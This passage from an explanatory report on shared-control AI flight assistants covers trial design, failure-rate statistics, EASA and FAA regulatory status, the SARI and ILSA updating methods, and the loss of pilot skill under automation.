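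In the trial, pilots took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond to instructions, but individual times ranged from under one second to more than ten. They took an average of 17 seconds to respond to the early guidance, including time spent talking to air traffic control. Some pilots lost their safety margin by returning to their route too soon.

A trial of a shared-control assistant should compare at least three conditions: the pilot alone, the pilot with the new assistant, and the pilot with an assistant trained without simulated pilots. Comparing the two assistants shows whether training with simulated pilots helped, which the drone-landing trial could not establish. The trial should also include the assistant flying without a pilot, to show whether the pilot's input improves the result.

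Participants need enough practice to learn the controls before scoring begins. Otherwise, the trial may measure how quickly they get used to the joystick. The researchers should still report the practice flights, because eventual users will also have a first flight with the assistant.

If each person tries every condition, the order should vary so that practice doesn't always favour the same one. Varying the order is not enough if one condition changes how people fly in the next. Suppose beginners land 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an assistant. Those who start with the assistant become careless and later land 40% of the time alone, while those who start alone later land 94% of the time with the assistant. Averaging the two orders gives 45% alone and 92% with the assistant, a difference of 47 points instead of 40. Where such carry-over is likely, each condition needs its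 own group of people.

The participants should resemble the intended users. If those users include both novices and experienced pilots, the researchers should divide each type evenly between the groups and report results for each type separately. Some of the assistants described earlier helped weak pilots but hindered experts, and a combined average could hide that difference.

A workload questionnaire after each condition can show whether the assistant makes flying easier, and recordings of stick movements can reveal effort that pilots don't notice. Testers need to report the rates of successes, crashes and flights that ran out of time separately, because a single score would hide trade-offs between them. In the Lunar Lander study by McMahan and colleagues, the selective assistant had a higher landing rate than constant assistance, but also a higher crash rate.

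The rarer outcome usually determines how many flights a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful landings from 50% to 90%, researchers need about 20 independent flights per condition. To detect a fall in crashes from 10% to 5%, they need about 430. A small trial can therefore show that an assistant helps people land but still be too small to show that it reduces crashes.

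### Supervised flight and the number of landings

In supervised flight, a safety pilot or automatic system can take over if the pair makes a mistake. The team can start with simulated pilots flying the real machine, as in the drone research, then bring in test pilots and finally the intended users. The team should add stronger winds and harder landing sites gradually.

Every takeover should count as a failure unless there is good evidence that the pair would have recovered. Otherwise, an effective safety system will make a poor assistant look reliable. Supervised pilots may also take more risks because they know that someone will rescue them.

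Even a perfect record leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is f, the probability of n independent landings without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a pair completes 280 test landings without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1.1%, or roughly one failure in every 94 landings. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 landings without a failure. The drone-landing trial had five failures in 280 assisted landings, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7% if the landings were independent.

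They probably were not, because each person landed ten times. If m landings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, a rough estimate of the number of independent landings they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 28 people fly ten landings each, and the outcomes of one person's landings have a correlation of 0.1, the 280 landings count as about 147 independent ones. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%. If each person's landings always turned out the same way, the 280 would count as only 28, and the upper limit would be about 10%. The correlation can't be estimated from a record with no failures, so the researchers have to assume a value or take it from other data. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people for more landings.

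The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. If pilots become careless as their trust grows, testers will learn little from the first ten landings about the failure rate by the hundredth.

### What regulators ask for

Much of what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published about AI is guidance or a proposal, not binding law.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
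|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since August 2024, with obligations taking effect in stages | Requirements for AI in general, which aviation authorities have to apply alongside aviation safety rules |
| EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 and not adopted as of September 2026 | Technical assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Planned for 2026, but still to come as of September | How the general framework applies to each area of aviation |
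| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance published in March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them, including human-AI teaming |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance published in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |

EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) says it concerns AI that assists people or collaborates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that EASA had not yet responded to them. Most of the assistants described here learned by reinforcement learning, which EASA (2026) added to its guidance only in the June draft. Comments on that draft closed on August 12.

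In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) classifies AI by how it works with people. Level 1 systems support a person's decisions, while Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Collision advice resembles Level 1, and an assistant that changes stick commands would probably be Level 2.

The paper stresses that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the human's role is realistic in those conditions, how people can override the system, and how the operator will detect declining performance after release. These questions are not legal requirements, and the paper sets no minimum number of test flights.

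The FAA has started from individual applications instead of a general framework. It uses documents called issue papers to work out how a new design can meet existing rules, so the requirements can differ between products. In June, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that leaders of the two agencies would regularly review work on certification and flight-deck automation.

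Existing certification standards apply to learned systems. For large aeroplanes, section 25.1302 of both the US and European standards requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the installed equipment.

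## Updating the assistant and protecting the pilot's skill

Release tests cover one version of the assistant. Afterwards, its designers can freeze that version, update it between sessions, or let it keep learning in flight.

| When the assistant changes | Fit to the pilot | Predictability for the pilot | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Limited to what it can infer about the pilot during a flight | The pilot has to learn its behaviour only once | One round of release tests |
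| Between sessions | Improves as recordings accumulate | Changes only at times the pilot knows about | Another round for each new version |
| During use | Can follow a pilot who changes within a flight | The same stick movement may have a different effect minutes later | Has to cover the learning rule and whatever it might learn |

A frozen assistant can still respond to individual pilots. The drone-landing assistant infers which platform each pilot wants without any change to its network.

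Learning during use makes sense when an aircraft is damaged and can't wait for an update, but the pilot and assistant then learn at the same time, which causes difficulties. For ordinary flying, updating between sessions seems the better compromise, because engineers can test a new version before anyone flies with it. The two methods below work this way, although the only tests with people have used robot arms.

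### SARI: learning from repeated tasks

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) relies on people repeating everyday tasks. Its wheelchair-mounted arm needs no list of tasks. After the user has steered it to the fridge door several times, the arm should recognise the movement and take over part of it.

1. Recognise the task. One network turns the arm's positions and the person's commands so far into a short list of numbers that represents the task. Like Javdani's method, it leaves out the robot's own commands.
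2. Replicate what the person did before. Another network takes the arm's position and the task numbers, and outputs the command that this person gave in similar situations.
3. Return control if the behaviour looks unfamiliar. A separate network compares the person's latest command with past ones and outputs a confidence, which sets the robot's share of control. It learns what "unfamiliar" means from distorted copies of the recordings.
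4. Add the new recording to the data and retrain all three networks before the next interaction.

The arm executes an average of the person's and the robot's commands, weighted by the robot's share of control. If the robot mistakes a new goal for an old one, it pulls the arm towards the old one. Suppose the person and the robot each command a speed proportional to the distance from their own goal. The arm then stops short of the person's goal by the robot's share multiplied by the distance between the goals. With a share of 0.6 and goals 10 centimetres apart, it stops 6 centimetres from where the person wanted. The danger is greatest when the goals are close together, as two neighbouring landing pads might be, because with more distant goals the robot detects that the person's commands are unfamiliar and gives up control.

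Ten people tested the learning itself by reaching for a cup and opening a drawer nine times each, with the software retraining after every three attempts. After six recordings, they had to steer for significantly less of the drawer task than with the joystick alone (p < 0.001). Learning the new tasks didn't significantly worsen the robot's help with old ones. However, the only comparison on the new tasks was with plain joystick control, so the study can't show how much better an updated assistant is than a well-prepared frozen one.

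Another ten people used the arm to cook, dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup and stirring. To save time, the researchers trained these models on experts' recordings, so this study tested recognition and the return of control but not learning from each user. An earlier method called CASA kept its confidence near the maximum its settings allowed during tasks it had not been trained on, and it slowed people down. SARI returned control to the users, and nine of the ten preferred it. One disabled person who regularly uses robot arms also tried the system remotely for an hour, with encouraging results on two tasks the robot had already learned.

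There may be a limit to how much one model can learn. In tests with a simulated person, accuracy held up as the number of goals grew to 20, but performance fell as the number of skills, such as stabbing fruit or pushing a bowl, grew to eight. Different skills pass through similar positions, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### ILSA: adjusting after every attempt

A familiar task can also change, for instance when someone puts up a shelf in the arm's usual path. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ILSA (Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy) for such cases. ILSA updates after each attempt, so each update has very little new data to learn from.

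1. Pretrain on 50 simulated movements per task. These run in straight lines between the necessary positions, with no obstacles, and come with made-up joystick commands that point roughly the right way.
2. During use, compare the network's proposed motion with the person's command. If their directions are within 60 degrees of each other, the arm follows the network. Otherwise it pauses briefly, and if the person keeps pushing the same way, it obeys the person.
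3. Correct the recording. Suppose the network moves the arm from A up to B, where it hits the shelf, and the person brings it down to C. The software replaces this path with a straight line from A to C, so that the network learns neither the mistake nor the recovery.
4. Fine-tune the network. It predicts a motion from the scene alone, then a final motion that also takes the person's command into account. The new recordings train both predictions, while the old simulated movements train only the first. This keeps the earlier knowledge in use without letting it swamp the few new examples.
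5. Update only the part of the network that processes the scene, and leave the rest unchanged.

To test these choices, one researcher repeated a cereal-pouring task with each version of the method. With the full version, the average time fell from 55.2 seconds to 35.6 over four trials. Versions that trained on uncorrected recordings, used only new data or updated the whole network did worse.

The main study had 20 participants, none of whom reported any experience of controlling robots remotely. They poured cereal from a cup under a shelf into a bowl on top of the shelf, and put a pill bottle away in a drawer. Everyone did each task four times with the joystick alone and four times with an assistant. Ten people used ILSA as the assistant, and the other ten used the same kind of pretrained assistant, kept frozen.

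| Task | First trial with ILSA | Fourth trial with ILSA | Average time saved compared with the joystick alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 92.1 s | 47.9 s | 10.2 s (13%) |
| Pill bottle | 82.0 s | 52.7 s | 68.4 s (51%) |

By the fourth trial, people with ILSA were significantly faster than people with the frozen assistant in both tasks (p < 0.01 and p < 0.001). The groups' times with the joystick alone did not differ significantly, so ILSA's lead probably didn't come from more skilful participants. This is good evidence that updating can help, but the tasks favoured updating because Tao and colleagues deliberately used obstacles that were missing from the pretraining. They did not test whether the updated assistant had become worse at the same tasks without obstacles.

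The third step would also need care in flight. If a pilot overrides the assistant to fly around a tree, a straight line from the start of the mistake to the end of the correction may pass through the tree.

### How updating goes wrong

SARI learns to predict a person's commands, but people may stop giving them once they trust an assistant, as Jonnavittula and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that at some point in a task, half the recordings contain a full push and the other half, made after the person began to rely on the robot, contain none. The best single prediction is half a push, so the help could fade just as the person comes to depend on it. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only interactions in which the person corrects the robot, but that would fill the data with unusually difficult attempts.

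Recent recordings may also lack rare situations. If one landing in 50 has a strong crosswind, a batch of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. An assistant that trains only on such batches can gradually lose its ability to handle crosswinds.

Fitting the assistant closely to one pilot can also be harmful. Suppose a pilot habitually lands at 0.8 metres per second when the safe limit is 0.6. An assistant that imitates this pilot will stop slowing the descent. The assistant and the pilot will then disagree less, which may look like progress even though the pilot still lands too fast.

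| Problem | Sign in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from commands that the assistant's help has altered | The pilot moves the stick less, and the assistant predicts assisted commands much better than unassisted ones | Test its predictions on short, safe stretches of flight recorded with assistance off |
| Forgetting rare cases | Overrides and takeovers cluster in conditions missing from recent training data | Replay a fixed set of rare cases after every update |
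| Copying a bad habit | Disagreements become rarer while landings get closer to the safety limits | Compare landing speed and accuracy with the previous version's, using several pilot models |

### Practice that leaves the pilot more skilled

Even an assistant that updates well may leave its pilot less able to fly alone. *Proximal State Nudging*, published in May 2026, presents an assistant that plans for this by steering learners towards situations where practice should help them most. It estimates how "learnable" each state s is from the difference that help makes there:

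$$\text{learnability}(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\text{ assisted}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\text{ alone}]$$

R is the reward for the task, and the software rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A bend that a driver already takes well scores low, because help adds nothing. A situation where the driver would fail even with help should also score low. If a strong assistant can rescue a beginner from a spin, the spin scores high whether or not the beginner learns anything from it.

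The assistant scores several possible paths by a weighted sum of average learnability and reward, then takes the first step of the highest-scoring path. With equal weights, a path with a learnability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.7, which beats the 0.55 scored by a path with a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9. The assistant also helps less in learnable states, so that learners can see the effects of their own actions. It multiplies the normal level of assistance by one minus the learnability, so a level of 0.8 drops to 0.2 where learnability is 0.75.

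Sixty people, mostly university students, tried the method in a driving simulator. Half raced around a track and half practised parallel parking. Everyone drove without help before and after practice, and the study measured skill by the change between those drives. In each task, ten people practised alone, ten with ordinary blended assistance that had 80% of the control, and ten with nudging.

In racing, people who practised with nudging improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who practised with blended assistance. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had about twice as many collisions during practice as the nudging group. The nudging group also improved more than those who practised alone in smoothness and in following an expert's path.

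In parking, the nudging group improved more than both other groups in speed and collisions after the assistance was removed. The advantage was clear mainly at a starting angle that nobody had practised, where the gain was more than seven times that from blended assistance. During practice, nudging led to fewer collisions than practising alone but more than blended assistance.

These experiments measured how much beginners improved in a session of about an hour. They did not test whether the improvement lasted, or whether skilled drivers lose ability after months of assistance.

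### What automation does to skilled pilots

Evidence about experienced people comes mostly from airline pilots who use autopilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off.

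The pilots had much more trouble with thinking tasks. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. When the researchers made the altimeter lag and disabled the warning, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but only 11 checked the other instruments, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to have more trouble with navigation and the airspeed failure.

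*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand skills. It tested 126 airline pilots on a manually flown approach. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies' results may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet, while *Flying the Needles* averaged deviations of every size.

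Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so neither can show how much skill each pilot lost. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment outside aviation that had a comparison group. People with AI help solved more fraction problems than people without it, but after losing that help they solved fewer and gave up more often. Some of that gap may come from the screening, which removed weak participants more reliably from the group without AI.

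Shared control might preserve manual flying skills better than an autopilot, because the pilot keeps moving the stick. But the pilot is practising flying with corrections. The drone volunteers who later flew unaided did badly, but no group had practised without assistance for comparison.

Testing is needed to find out whether pilots can still fly unaided, because they may overestimate their own skill. Gillen (2010) reports in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on all five basic manoeuvres fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

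### An update procedure

The following procedure suits an assistant that changes between sessions.

1. Give every policy a version number and store it with its settings and training data. In the flight logs, record the pilot's command, the assistant's output and the executed command separately, so that engineers can later tell who did what.
2. Test the new version against stored pilot models and a fixed set of rare cases, and compare it with the current version. With 1,000 simulated landings each, a fall in success from 95% to 92% is unlikely to be chance, but with 100 each it easily could be. Include a model of a pilot who is used to the old version, because a better assistant can still catch that pilot out.
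3. Tell the pilot what changed in terms of what they will notice, such as "the drone now slows down earlier above the pad". Let them try it at a safe height before they have to rely on it.
4. Test the pilot without assistance before their first assisted flight and at regular intervals afterwards, in a simulator if necessary. Include navigation and faulty instruments as well as stick control. If performance falls, schedule unassisted practice and don't penalise the pilot. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that airline pilots avoid flying manually for fear that monitoring software will flag their deviations.
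5. Keep the previous version ready to restore, and decide in advance which results would trigger a return to it. Going back is also a change for a pilot who has adapted to the new version, so they need a warning and some practice. Switching the assistant off is a safe alternative only for pilots who have recently shown that they can fly without it.
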